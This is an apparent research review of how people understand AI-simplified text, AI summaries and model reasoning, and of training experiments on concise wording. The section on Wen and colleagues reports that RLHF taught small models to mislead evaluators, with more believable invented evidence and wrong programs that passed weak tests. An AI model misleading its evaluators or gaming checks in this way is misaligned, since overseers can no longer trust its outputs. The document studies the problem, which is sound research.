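Eye-tracking can measure the effort of reading separately from comprehension. In *The Effect of Text Simplification on Reading Fluency and Reading Comprehension*, Gruteke Klein, Shubi and colleagues used it to study 180 native English speakers, mostly university students, as they read the OneStop *Guardian* articles. Professional staff at a language-teaching website wrote the simplified versions without AI, so the study measures the effect of skilled human simplification.

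Each person read 54 paragraphs, half of them original and half simplified. After each paragraph, they answered one question without being able to look back at it. The questions were the same for both versions.

| Measure | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at each word they didn't skip | 311 ms | 299 ms |
| Reading speed | 4.6 words per second | 4.8 words per second |
| Correct answers | 80.0% | 82.4% |
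| Time to answer | 9.5 seconds | 9.5 seconds |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in answering time. At the individual level, 76 of the 180 readers (42%) spent significantly less time per word on the simplified paragraphs, but only four (2%) answered significantly more questions correctly.

These two percentages make the contrast look larger than it is. Each person's reading time is measured over thousands of words, so even a small change is detectable, but their accuracy is based on only 27 answers per version. Someone who got 80% right on the originals would need close to 100% on the simplified paragraphs for the gain to be statistically significant. At the usual significance threshold, about 2.5% of readers would appear to improve by chance, so the four readers are no evidence about who benefits. Gruteke Klein and colleagues describe their accuracy estimates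 as less reliable than the reading times. The average gain of 2.3 points is better evidence, and it is not far from the 3.9 points in the Google trial.

For a busy reader, the clearest benefit may be that the simplified paragraphs were shorter, averaging 97 words compared with 120 for the originals. At the measured speeds, a simplified paragraph takes about 20 seconds to read and an original about 26, and readers of the simplified version answered at least as well. But the editors did not always make the wording easier, as people spent significantly more time per word on the simplified version in 21% of the paragraphs.

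### Second-language readers

Results conflict on whether simplification helps second-language readers, though it should help most where the language itself is the obstacle. Murphy Odo (2025), in *Comprehensibility of AI-generated and human simplified texts for L2 learners*, compared an original passage with two simplified versions, one by human experts and one by an AI system. After accounting for readers' familiarity with the topic, he found neither simplified version easier to understand than the original.

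Familiarity with the topic matters here because its effect can look like a benefit from simplification. If more of the people who get the simplified version of a passage about volcanoes happen to have studied them, their group will score higher, and a researcher who hasn't measured familiarity will credit the rewriting. The experts' version gave no benefit either, so the result isn't only about AI. It may not extend to other passages, because a single text could be unusually easy to follow in its original form, or so unfamiliar that simpler wording doesn't help.

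An earlier study by Murphy Odo, described in the news article *Automatic text simplification* (2022), did find that automatic simplification made English text easier to understand, but only for learners above a certain reading level. Learners below that level may know too few English words to understand even the simplified version.

In *Does AI Simplification of Authentic Blog Texts Improve Reading Comprehension*, Çelik, Yangın Ersanlı and Arslanbay (2024) had 105 university students in Turkey, all learning English, read both original blog texts and texts simplified by ChatGPT. The students scored significantly higher on the simplified texts, both in comprehension and in drawing inferences, but were no less anxious about reading. Comparing each student's scores on the two kinds of text controls for differences in vocabulary and general ability, but not for differences in how much a student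 knows about each topic, the factor that changed Murphy Odo's result.

*The effect of text modification on comprehension and the exploration of perceptions* reports a study of 230 intermediate learners of Turkish, half of whom read an authentic text and half a modified one. Their total scores did not differ significantly, but readers of the modified text did better on two questions about the modified sections. This suggests that overall scores can hide an improvement when most questions are about unchanged sections. The learners also found the authentic text harder but engaged with it more deeply, so a teacher might still prefer it.

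Shanahan on Literacy's *AI and Reading Comprehension* describes the research on AI-simplified text as a handful of studies with mixed results and inadequate analysis. The studies mostly show that AI can lower a text's estimated grade level, but it remains unclear whether readers understand the simplified text any better.

### Summaries in place of the original

People often ask an assistant for a summary instead of reading the document. Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, measured how this and other uses of AI affect comprehension. They tested 195 people aged 18 to 22 on reading passages from the ACT, a US college admissions exam. Each person read five passages, one without help and one with each of four tools based on GPT-4. One tool replaced the passage with a summary, another arranged it as an outline,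 and the other two were chatbots that discussed it with the reader. Everyone then answered the exam's own ten questions with the passage hidden, except for a short excerpt when a question referred to particular lines.

The researchers split participants into two halves by their score on the passage they read without help. In the higher-scoring half, the average score was 82.5% with the full passage and 66.5% with the summary. The summary appeared to help the lower-scoring half, whose average rose from 44.9% with the full passage to 55.4% with the summary. Etkin and colleagues conclude that AI tools help weaker readers and harm stronger ones.

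This way of grouping people creates much of the pattern by itself. A score on a single ten-question quiz depends partly on luck. People who score 90% have on average been lucky and will tend to score lower on their next passage whatever tool they use, while people who score 40% have on average been unlucky and will tend to score higher. This is called regression to the mean. The team also reports that people with higher unaided scores benefited less from the tools, with a correlation of −0.785. That figure has the same problem, because the benefit is the score with a tool minus the unaided score, so any luck that raises or lowers the unaided score moves the benefit in the opposite direction.

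The researchers also grouped people by their earlier scores on the SAT or ACT admissions tests. This comparison was safer because luck on the day of the experiment could not affect those scores.

| Group | Full passage | AI summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher SAT/ACT score | 76.5% | 67.6% | −8.9 points |
| Lower SAT/ACT score | 66.2% | 61.5% | −4.7 points |
| Took neither test | 62.1% | 56.8% | −5.3 points |

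All three groups scored lower with the summary, so the apparent benefit for weaker readers disappeared, though only the first group's drop was statistically significant. The average score across all 195 participants fell from about 69% to 62%. The stronger readers may have lost more than the others, but a four-point difference between the first two groups' losses is weak evidence with about 70 people in each group.

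In the eye-tracking study, Gruteke Klein and colleagues report that people with low scores on the original paragraphs gained most from simplification, with a correlation of 0.66. This result calls for similar caution because they too calculated the gain from the same scores they used to identify weak readers.

The exam questions in Etkin and colleagues' study were about the full passage, and GPT-4's summaries had to leave some of it out, so the fall in scores doesn't show that the summaries were unclear. The researchers suggest that lost detail and nuance explain the result for strong readers. They had predicted that the summary would not affect accuracy, so even people studying the problem underestimated how much the omissions would matter. A reader who has only the summary is even less likely to notice the omissions, because nothing in it marks them.

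### Meaning lost in simplification

Comprehension questions can also detect meaning that a rewrite has lost. Agrawal and Carpuat used them this way in 2024 to test systems that are now old. Their readers were 112 native English speakers who did not need simplified text. If such readers can answer a question from the original but not from the rewrite, the problem is probably in the rewrite.

The test covered 60 paragraphs from the *Guardian* articles in OneStopQA, with three questions each. Readers saw a paragraph in one of 11 versions: the original, a simplification by a professional, or the output of one of nine automatic systems. The researchers added a fifth answer option, "unanswerable", for cases where the paragraph didn't support any answer.

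| Version | Correct | Plausible misreading | "Unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% | 6.1% | 12.2% |
| Human simplification | 77.2% | 5.6% | 14.4% |
| MUSS, the best automatic system | 76.1% | 6.7% | 13.9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 74.4% | 9.4% | 15.0% |
| Keep it Simple, the worst system | 20.5% | 7.2% | 64.4% |

Agrawal and Carpuat stress that even with the best system, readers marked at least 14% of the questions as unanswerable. But readers marked about as many unanswerable with the human-written texts, including 12% with the original. Many of these questions require a difficult inference, and cautious readers marked them unanswerable. The best systems therefore lost little of the information that these questions test.

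The test detects large failures much better than small ones. Keep it Simple cut the average paragraph from 137 words to 74, which removed most of the answers to the questions. For the better systems, each percentage is based on 180 responses, so differences of less than about nine points could be chance. Readers of ChatGPT's versions chose the plausible misreading more often than readers of the original did. That would be worrying if it held up in a larger study, because misled readers don't know they have misunderstood.

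Questions also can't detect changes in meaning that they don't cover, and Agrawal and Carpuat acknowledge that theirs cover only part of each paragraph. The passage that produced the Google trial's largest gain contains an example. The original describes the lung condition as "increasingly recognized", while Gemini's version calls it "a lung condition that's becoming more common". Doctors may recognise a disease more often because they have learned to look for it, even if no more people have it. Neither readers' answers about gas exchange nor their confidence would reveal this mistake, and the rewrite that taught them about gas exchange may also have misled them about whether the disease is becoming more common.

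The scoring that produced Gemini's instructions penalized information loss only lightly. Guidroz and colleagues had one model rate each rewrite's readability from 1 to 10, while another compared its claims with those of the original. Each entirely missing claim added 2 to the error score, and each false addition added 4. The team divided the total by ten and subtracted it from the readability rating. A rewrite could therefore drop five whole claims and break even if its readability rose by one point. The team set these weights by judgment. A hospital that simplifies instructions for taking a medicine might reasonably want a much higher penalty for missing claims, because patients can't act on a warning that was left out.

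### Prose without a request for simplicity

Success in the AI trials above is weak evidence that an assistant's ordinary prose is easy to understand. In every trial, the model was following an instruction to simplify, summarise or explain a text. A model that can explain lung disease on request may still write "verified red" when it reports on a bug. The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 or their contemporaries) were also older than the assistants whose compressed style Clark and colleagues studied.

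A survey of news readers used text closer to ordinary writing, but it collected opinions rather than testing comprehension. According to *Human-Written Articles Easier To Grasp Than AI-Written Ones*, researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich asked more than 3,000 people in the UK to rate one of 24 articles each. Journalists had produced half of the articles alone and half with AI assistance. Readers rated the AI-assisted articles significantly less comprehensible, even though journalists had edited them, and objected to inappropriate, complex or uncommon words. Guo and colleagues' readers saw no such difference between human and AI summaries, so whether people notice unclear AI prose probably depends on the genre and the instructions given to the model.

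An agent's report has no original text behind it, so questions for testing it should come from the work the agent did, which is documented in the changed code and the session record. For the invented report, testers should ask whether a user would find out about the error, not what the guard is gated on. Programmers may already know what "swallows" means, so testers should report the scores of programmers and non-programmers separately.

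## Experiments on checking AI answers and reasoning

A comprehension test doesn't measure whether readers can tell true claims from false ones. If the invented agent report were wrong and the program did report its error, a reader who got full marks on the plain version would have a false belief, while a reader baffled by the opaque version would not. To test checking, researchers need some texts they know are right and others they know are wrong, and they have to ask readers which are which.

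### Acceptance, confidence and time

The basic results are how often readers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, which researchers call the false positive rate. Researchers have to keep the two rates separate because a clearer style can raise both. As an invented example, suppose readers judge 100 answers, 70 of them right, in two styles.

| | Opaque style | Clear style |
|---|---|---|
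| Right answers accepted | 49 of 70 (70%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 30 (40%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Correct judgments in total | 67 | 75 |

Total accuracy rises by eight points because the clear style makes readers 20 points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, and most of the answers are right. If only 30 of the 100 were right, the same acceptance rates would give 63 correct judgments for the opaque style and 55 for the clear one.

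Many experiments ask readers how confident they are that an answer is right, which allows two further measures. The first is calibration, or whether confidence matches accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by the reader's stated confidence and calculate

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers × |average confidence − proportion right|).

Suppose a reader rates 100 answers. The reader gives 60 of them 90% confidence, and 42 of those (70%) are right. The reader gives the other 40 answers 50% confidence, and half of those are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

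The second measure is discrimination, which researchers often report as the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a reader has more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone who says "70%" about every answer, when 70% of them are right, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

Time matters too, because checking takes up readers' time and the time limit in a test can affect what they find. A programmer with an hour and the source code may find a fault that nobody would find in three minutes, so an error rate applies only to the time limit used in the test.

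### Longer explanations and unearned confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers, using only the question and the model's explanation. The questions were either multiple choice, ranging from high school to professional exam level, or short-answer trivia.

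The researchers compared readers' confidence with each model's confidence, which they measured using the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. Readers never saw these probabilities. In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual way.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
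| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the readers. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

A second experiment varied the explanations' length and stated certainty. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Readers were more confident when responses were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, perhaps because Steyvers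 and colleagues varied the stated certainty regardless of whether the answer was right, so "I am sure" was often misleading.

These readers had little other information for judging the answers. They answered 51% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with GPT-3.5's help, and the model alone answered 52% correctly. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An expert might have found the flaws in the long explanations, but participants who rated their own knowledge highly did not do significantly better.

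A layperson shouldn't take a page of plausible reasons as evidence that the answer is right. This result doesn't support compressed writing, because the shortest responses left out the reasoning but still used clear sentences.

Stating uncertainty honestly worked better than adding reasons. When the researchers selected cases in which the stated certainty happened to match the model's confidence, calibration and discrimination improved for all three models. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because readers who learn that an answer is doubtful still don't know which one is right.

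A citation lets readers check a claim against its source, but a label such as "supported" may discourage them from looking. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of asking whether a company is doing well, with its quarterly report as the source. Answering requires a judgment about what counts as doing well, which no sentence in the report settles. For future work, they propose telling readers how each claim follows from its source, for instance as a quotation, a paraphrase or a deduction that needs an extra assumption. They did not test this on readers.

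### Human-feedback training and evaluators' errors

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may be one reason AI explanations can be too convincing, since people tend to prefer detailed explanations. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured a related effect directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers from before and after such training.

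The experiments used two tasks and two small models of the time, each with seven billion parameters. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run tests.

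The team tried two rewards for the reading task. Both came from reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, the team had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

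| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after the models were trained, although the models were barely more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators' judgments after training were less accurate than chance.

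The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the extra errors. The increase was also widespread. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the models were trained. When the team trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

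After training, arguments for wrong answers in the reading task became easier to follow, while wrong programs in the programming task became harder to follow, yet people accepted more wrong answers in both tasks. In the reading task, a model before training might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made the error easier to spot. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In the programming task, wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named parts that each do one job) and more tangled logic after training. Students who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs passed. A legibility score alone would not have predicted the increase in acceptance in either task.

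The three-minute time limit makes the reading result look worse than it might be in careful use. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take well over ten minutes to read at the speed that Gruteke Klein and colleagues measured, so evaluators couldn't have read a whole passage. The limit may be a fair imitation of how busy users check AI answers, but the result gives little evidence about patient readers. In the programming half of the study, a program can compute whether code passes the two tests, so the training is closer to verifiable-reward training with a weak check than to training on people's preferences. The team defends substituting the tests for human judgments by showing that they agreed with evaluators' judgments (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as evaluators agreed with one another (0.63).

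Wen and colleagues tested small models that are now old, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how often current assistants mislead people. But their experiments show that ordinary training methods can make a model mislead people without any developer intending it.

### Planted errors in reasoning text

Reasoning text ought to make checking easier, because a reader can look for the step that went wrong. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) separates three things that such text might help a reader do: see how the steps depend on one another, find errors, and trust the output only as much as the evidence justifies. The paper treats the first as necessary for the other two, because people check only when checking takes little effort.

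Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested the second and third. They had a model reason step by step about 400 everyday moral situations, each an image with a short text, and judge each one acceptable or unacceptable. They left some of the reasoning unchanged and inserted one kind of error in the rest. Each of 800 online workers then read a single example, said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system.

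| Reasoning text | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| An invented detail added | 66.3% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

Readers also reported errors in clean text, so some of the 39% who objected to a missing step had probably not noticed the gap. These readers had also just been asked to look for errors, which few users of an assistant do unprompted. Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models. Models that tried to find the planted errors tended to overlook missing steps, as people did. Likewise, a product manager can object to a contradiction in an agent's report, but can't easily object to an error that the report never mentions.

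Tone also affected checking. Words such as "clearly" and "definitely" made readers less likely to report an error, though their agreement and trust stayed about the same. By the study's estimate, a reader with a 40% chance of reporting an error when the wording was neutral would have about a 29% chance when it was confident.

The researchers also found that people who agreed with the verdict reported fewer errors in the reasoning, and they conclude that people judge reasoning by whether they like the verdict. But finding errors could instead have led people to disagree, since an error is a good reason to reject a verdict. Moral verdicts are also especially hard to check because readers can't look up the answer.

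### Which sentences the model used

To find a planted error, readers must understand what the text asserts. Readers who treat reasoning text as a record of how the model reached its answer also need to know which steps the model relied on. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can identify those steps.

They used DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, two open models whose reasoning text is public, on 15 simple school mathematics problems that both models solve. They built their questions from counterfactuals, meaning versions of the text in which one thing is different:

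1. They split each reasoning text into sentences and picked a target sentence.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target sentence again. They turned off the randomness in the model's word choice, so that only the deletion could cause a change. They never deleted the sentence directly before the target, because the model would just have written that sentence again.
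3. Another model rated from 0 to 10 how similar the new sentence was in meaning to the original. A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and 8 or more meant that it hadn't. The researchers left out everything in between.
4. Each question showed the text up to the target and offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced it. As a hint, it also showed how the target would begin if that sentence were missing.

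Let M(*q*, *s*) be the next sentence the model writes after problem *q* and the sentences *s*. Sentence *c* influences the target when M(*q*, *s*) and M(*q*, *s* without *c*) differ in meaning.

The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each answered the same 50 questions, with a bonus for high scores. They averaged 29.0% correct, when guessing would give 25%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with scientific or technical backgrounds did no better than others, and neither did people familiar with reasoning text. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds per question, and taking longer didn't help.

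Pooling their answers helped only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, and that option was right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract and 40% according to its results section. The 40% figure fits the count better, because ten right answers out of 25 is 40% and eleven is 44%. With so few questions, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 23% to 59%, so even these shared answers may have been no better than chance. But people often agreed on a wrong account of what the model had done.

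In one of these questions, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. The target sentence is "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." Most participants thought that it depended on an earlier sentence giving the "four times" relation. Deleting that sentence changed nothing, presumably because the relation also appears in the problem and again just before the target. The right answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep", although that number also appears in the problem and elsewhere in the text. A person could not tell, even by reading carefully, which of the two repeated facts would affect the model's output if deleted. In another example, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which contains no mathematics.

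Both texts are fluent, and any adult can follow the arithmetic. Readers went wrong when they assumed that the model used its sentences as a person would. Levy and colleagues conclude that nobody should take reasoning text at face value as an explanation of how a model works. The experiment supports this, but its test is demanding and slightly odd. Deleting a sentence counts as influential even if the model only reorders its steps and reaches the same answer, so participants were partly predicting how the model would phrase things. Someone checking reasoning text for a harmful plan needs to recognise the plan, but may not need to know which sentence prompted which.

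The model also made a large difference. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than random guessing.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked a similar question about the final answer instead of the next sentence. They define the importance of a step as

advantage = probability of the final answer with the step − probability just before it.

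The researchers estimated each probability by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from the same point and counting how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice suggested, in nearly identical sentences, that there might be a mistake in the set-up. The first sentence made no difference to the outcome, but the second, which led the model to use the wrong sign in a point's position, raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

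The readers in this study were model judges. The more capable ones identified important steps better than a baseline that knew only how common such steps are, but scored far below the maximum that noise in the estimates allowed. A model trained for this task came close to that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but not on solutions with right ones. This is mildly encouraging for people who read reasoning text to find mistakes, because the steps that lead a model to a wrong answer seem easier to identify from the wording than the steps that lead it to the right one.

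Du and colleagues also found that important steps were rarer on easy problems. Their easiest collection was GSM8K, which Levy and colleagues also used for their problems. On such problems the model may more or less have its answer before it starts to write, so the text would contain few real dependencies for a reader to find. Levy and colleagues chose easy problems so that participants could follow the mathematics, but this may have made the test harder.

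### Scoring legibility and coverage

Even when readers can't reliably reconstruct a model's process, developers can still check whether the text is readable and complete. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a model judge that scores these two qualities separately, as legibility and coverage, each out of 4. For the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, the reasoning "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where 25 came from. A dreamlike passage in which clouds form the shapes of the calculation gets 2 for both.

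The team applied the judge only to hard tasks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, on the grounds that a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve them. Du and colleagues' findings on easy problems support that choice. The team also kept only correct solutions, because a model may write confused text when a problem is too hard for it, and they wanted to measure transparency separately from ability.

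To test the judge, the researchers first wrote increasingly damaged texts for one chemistry problem and revised the judge's instructions until its scores matched their own. The final agreement on that problem is therefore not independent evidence that the judge is accurate. They then automatically damaged a large set of real reasoning texts. Encoding the text, translating it into an invented language, or swapping in nonsense words cut legibility from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. Removing steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high.

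Finally, they scored five models' undamaged reasoning with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, then again with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores are percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility, Pro as judge | Legibility, Flash as judge | Coverage, Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
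| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 |

No text scored below 2 for legibility. The judge marked some texts down as repetitive or convoluted, and DeepSeek-R1 occasionally slipped into Chinese. Lapses in coverage were more common. For example, one Qwen solution seemed to rely on a concealed guess at a crucial step.

A score of 99% from this judge is weaker evidence of legibility than it appears. Most of the damage in the large test was severe, and a judge that detects an invented language may still miss a phrase like "verified red". One kind of damage did imitate the strange wording that earlier researchers had found in some models' real reasoning text. However, nobody compared the scores with how well people understood the texts. Emmons and colleagues point out that the judge's own ability determines which skipped steps it accepts, so a very capable judge may accept gaps that a person can't follow.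 They ran the second judge to check for favouritism, but both judges come from the same family as two of the models tested, and those two did at least as well on legibility as the others with either judge.

The high scores are compatible with the 29% that Levy and colleagues found, even though both studies used DeepSeek and Qwen models. The judge rated whether a person could follow the written reasoning, while participants in the human test had to identify which parts of it the model had used.

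Other researchers in 2026 also used models as readers but scored reasoning text differently. *Ring-Zero* (2026), about training a very large reasoning model, uses a model as a judge to compare two models' reasoning on the same problem and choose the one a person would find easier to understand. The criteria include whether each step follows from the last and whether the text is free of false claims. The second criterion mixes correctness with legibility, so a clear but mistaken argument would lose marks here but not under Emmons and colleagues' method.

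*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores efficiency partly by dividing 1 by the number of tokens or steps, and it penalizes repetition and changes of direction. The opaque version of the invented report would again score higher than the plain one on length alone. The paper's other measure is whether a weaker model, given the first part of the reasoning, can continue it successfully. It is harder to do well on this measure by leaving things out.

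*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), which studies how training with verifiable rewards changes a model's language, uses a similar test. It cuts off the reasoning for a mathematical word problem before the answer and asks a model to predict the answer. It also hides the problem, so the model can't ignore the reasoning and solve the problem from scratch. In a "self-legibility" version, models read their own text. If a model could finish its own reasoning but other models couldn't, that would suggest it had developed a private shorthand. The test would also work with people if the reasoning were cut early enough that they had to follow the argument rather than just complete the last sum.

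## Training experiments on clarity

In a training experiment, researchers start several runs from the same model, change one term of the reward and see how the wording changes. Comparing finished assistants can't show why they write as they do, because they differ in size, training text and reward. Training is expensive, so these experiments use small models or simple problems. Most measure only the text, without testing it on readers.

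### A length penalty on one-sentence descriptions

Clark and colleagues suspected that pressure to save tokens had pushed recent assistants towards the difficult constructions the researchers had counted. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. One description gives the event as "mail", the agent as "he", the recipient as "the kids" and the thing sent as "a book". Both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" fit this description, but the first is one token shorter.

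Linguists call such a choice an alternation. The training covered four alternations, shown here with invented examples. The last was a control in which neither wording saves anything.

| Alternation | Short wording | Long wording | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dative | sent her boss a letter | sent a letter to her boss | 1 |
| Object relative | the report the agent filed | the report that the agent filed | 1 |
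| Complement clause | said the test had failed | said that the test had failed | 1 |
| Particle | switched off the alarm | switched the alarm off | 0 |

The reward for a sentence *y* was

*R*(*y*) = *c* × *f* − λ × |*y*|.

Here *c* is 1 if the sentence contains every phrase from the description in its proper role and uses the right verb, and 0 otherwise. The format check *f* is 1 if the output is only a single, properly punctuated sentence. The last term multiplies the length penalty λ by the number of tokens.

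At each of 500 training steps, the model wrote 16 sentences for each of eight prompts. The training algorithm compared each sentence's reward with the average for its prompt and made the above-average sentences more likely. If all 16 sentences are correct, half use the short wording, and λ is 0.03, the short ones score 0.015 above the average and the long ones 0.015 below it. These differences are tiny compared with the full point that a wrong sentence loses, but when all the sentences for a prompt are correct, their rewards differ only because of length.

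The researchers tried four values of λ (0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1) and two values of β, the term that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour (0 and 0.04). They ran each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 24 runs.

### Why the preference depends on λ ÷ β

Write π(*y*) for the trained model's probability of writing *y*, and π₀(*y*) for the original model's. Training tries to maximise

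*J* = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*) ÷ π₀(*y*)],

where the second sum measures drift and the logarithm is the natural one. Clark and colleagues state the solution, which takes four steps to derive:

1. The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't improve *J*, so the derivative of *J* with respect to π(*y*) must be the same for every output.
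2. That derivative is *R*(*y*) − β log[π(*y*) ÷ π₀(*y*)] − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving gives π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*) ÷ β) ÷ *Z*, where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Dividing the result for the short wording *s* by the result for the long wording *l* cancels *Z*, leaving π(*s*) ÷ π(*l*) = [π₀(*s*) ÷ π₀(*l*)] × exp([*R*(*s*) − *R*(*l*)] ÷ β).
4. If both wordings are correct and the short one saves Δ tokens, their rewards differ by λΔ. Taking logarithms gives

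log[π(*s*) ÷ π(*l*)] = log[π₀(*s*) ÷ π₀(*l*)] + λΔ ÷ β.

The length penalty therefore adds λΔ ÷ β to the log-odds of the short wording. The table shows the resulting odds for a model that starts with even odds, with Δ = 1 and β = 0.04.

| λ | Added to the log-odds | Odds of the short wording | Share of short wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.28 to 1 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 0.75 | 2.12 to 1 | 68% |
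| 0.1 | 2.5 | 12.2 to 1 | 92% |

The result also depends on how often the model used the short wording before training. A model that started at 20% would reach about 75% at λ = 0.1. The penalty's effect depends only on the ratio of λ to β, so halving β has the same effect as doubling the length penalty, and even a very small penalty can change a model's style substantially if β is small enough. With β = 0 the formula gives no finite answer, and the preference for the short wording keeps growing as long as training continues. The percentages are predictions for a run that reaches the maximum, which may not happen in 500 steps.

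### What spread to other constructions

The share of short wordings rose with λ, gradually at β = 0.04 and steeply at β = 0. At β = 0, every run with a length penalty ended up using the short wording almost exclusively, over 98% of the time for the two alternations that involve "that".

In the runs with neither a length penalty nor a β term, the share of short wordings ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. If two wordings get the same reward and nothing keeps the model close to its original behavior, it can settle on one of them by chance. Some of the odd habits in assistants' prose may also have arisen by chance and serve no purpose, not even saving tokens.

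People are more likely to keep the optional word "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which is where it helps readers. In "The tester knew the answer was wrong", a reader may take "the answer" as the thing the tester knew, and then have to reinterpret the sentence at "was". A model that always drops "that" also drops it in sentences like this one.

Clark and colleagues then tested six alternations that they had left out of training, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to two complete sentences. The preference for leaving out "that" spread to "sure (that)" and "so (that)". Of the four unrelated alternations, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only at β = 0. The model didn't become more likely to choose active sentences over passive ones or "to" over "in order to", although each of these choices saves at least two tokens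 in nearly all of the test items. The fourth, "all the cookies" for "all of the cookies", had little room to change because the original model already nearly always preferred the short form. The model had learned to drop "that", and perhaps a few other habits, but not a general rule of saying everything in as few tokens as possible.

The experiment didn't test whether people found these sentences harder to understand, and some aren't, such as "He mailed the kids a book", which is as easy as the longer version. Each sentence also had to contain every phrase in the description word for word, so the model couldn't commit the worst faults of opaque style, such as leaving out a fact or replacing a plain phrase with jargon. The results are therefore much more useful for explaining why a model drops "that" than why it writes "The retry path swallows it".

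A model of this size also can't show what happened inside commercial models. Those are far larger and learn from many tasks and several kinds of reward, and an outsider can't rerun their training with one term removed. Clark and colleagues say they used a proxy because studying commercial models during training, which would have been ideal, isn't feasible. Their result makes a length penalty a plausible cause, but it can't establish that any developer's length penalty was large enough, or β small enough, to matter.

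### Reward for correct answers alone

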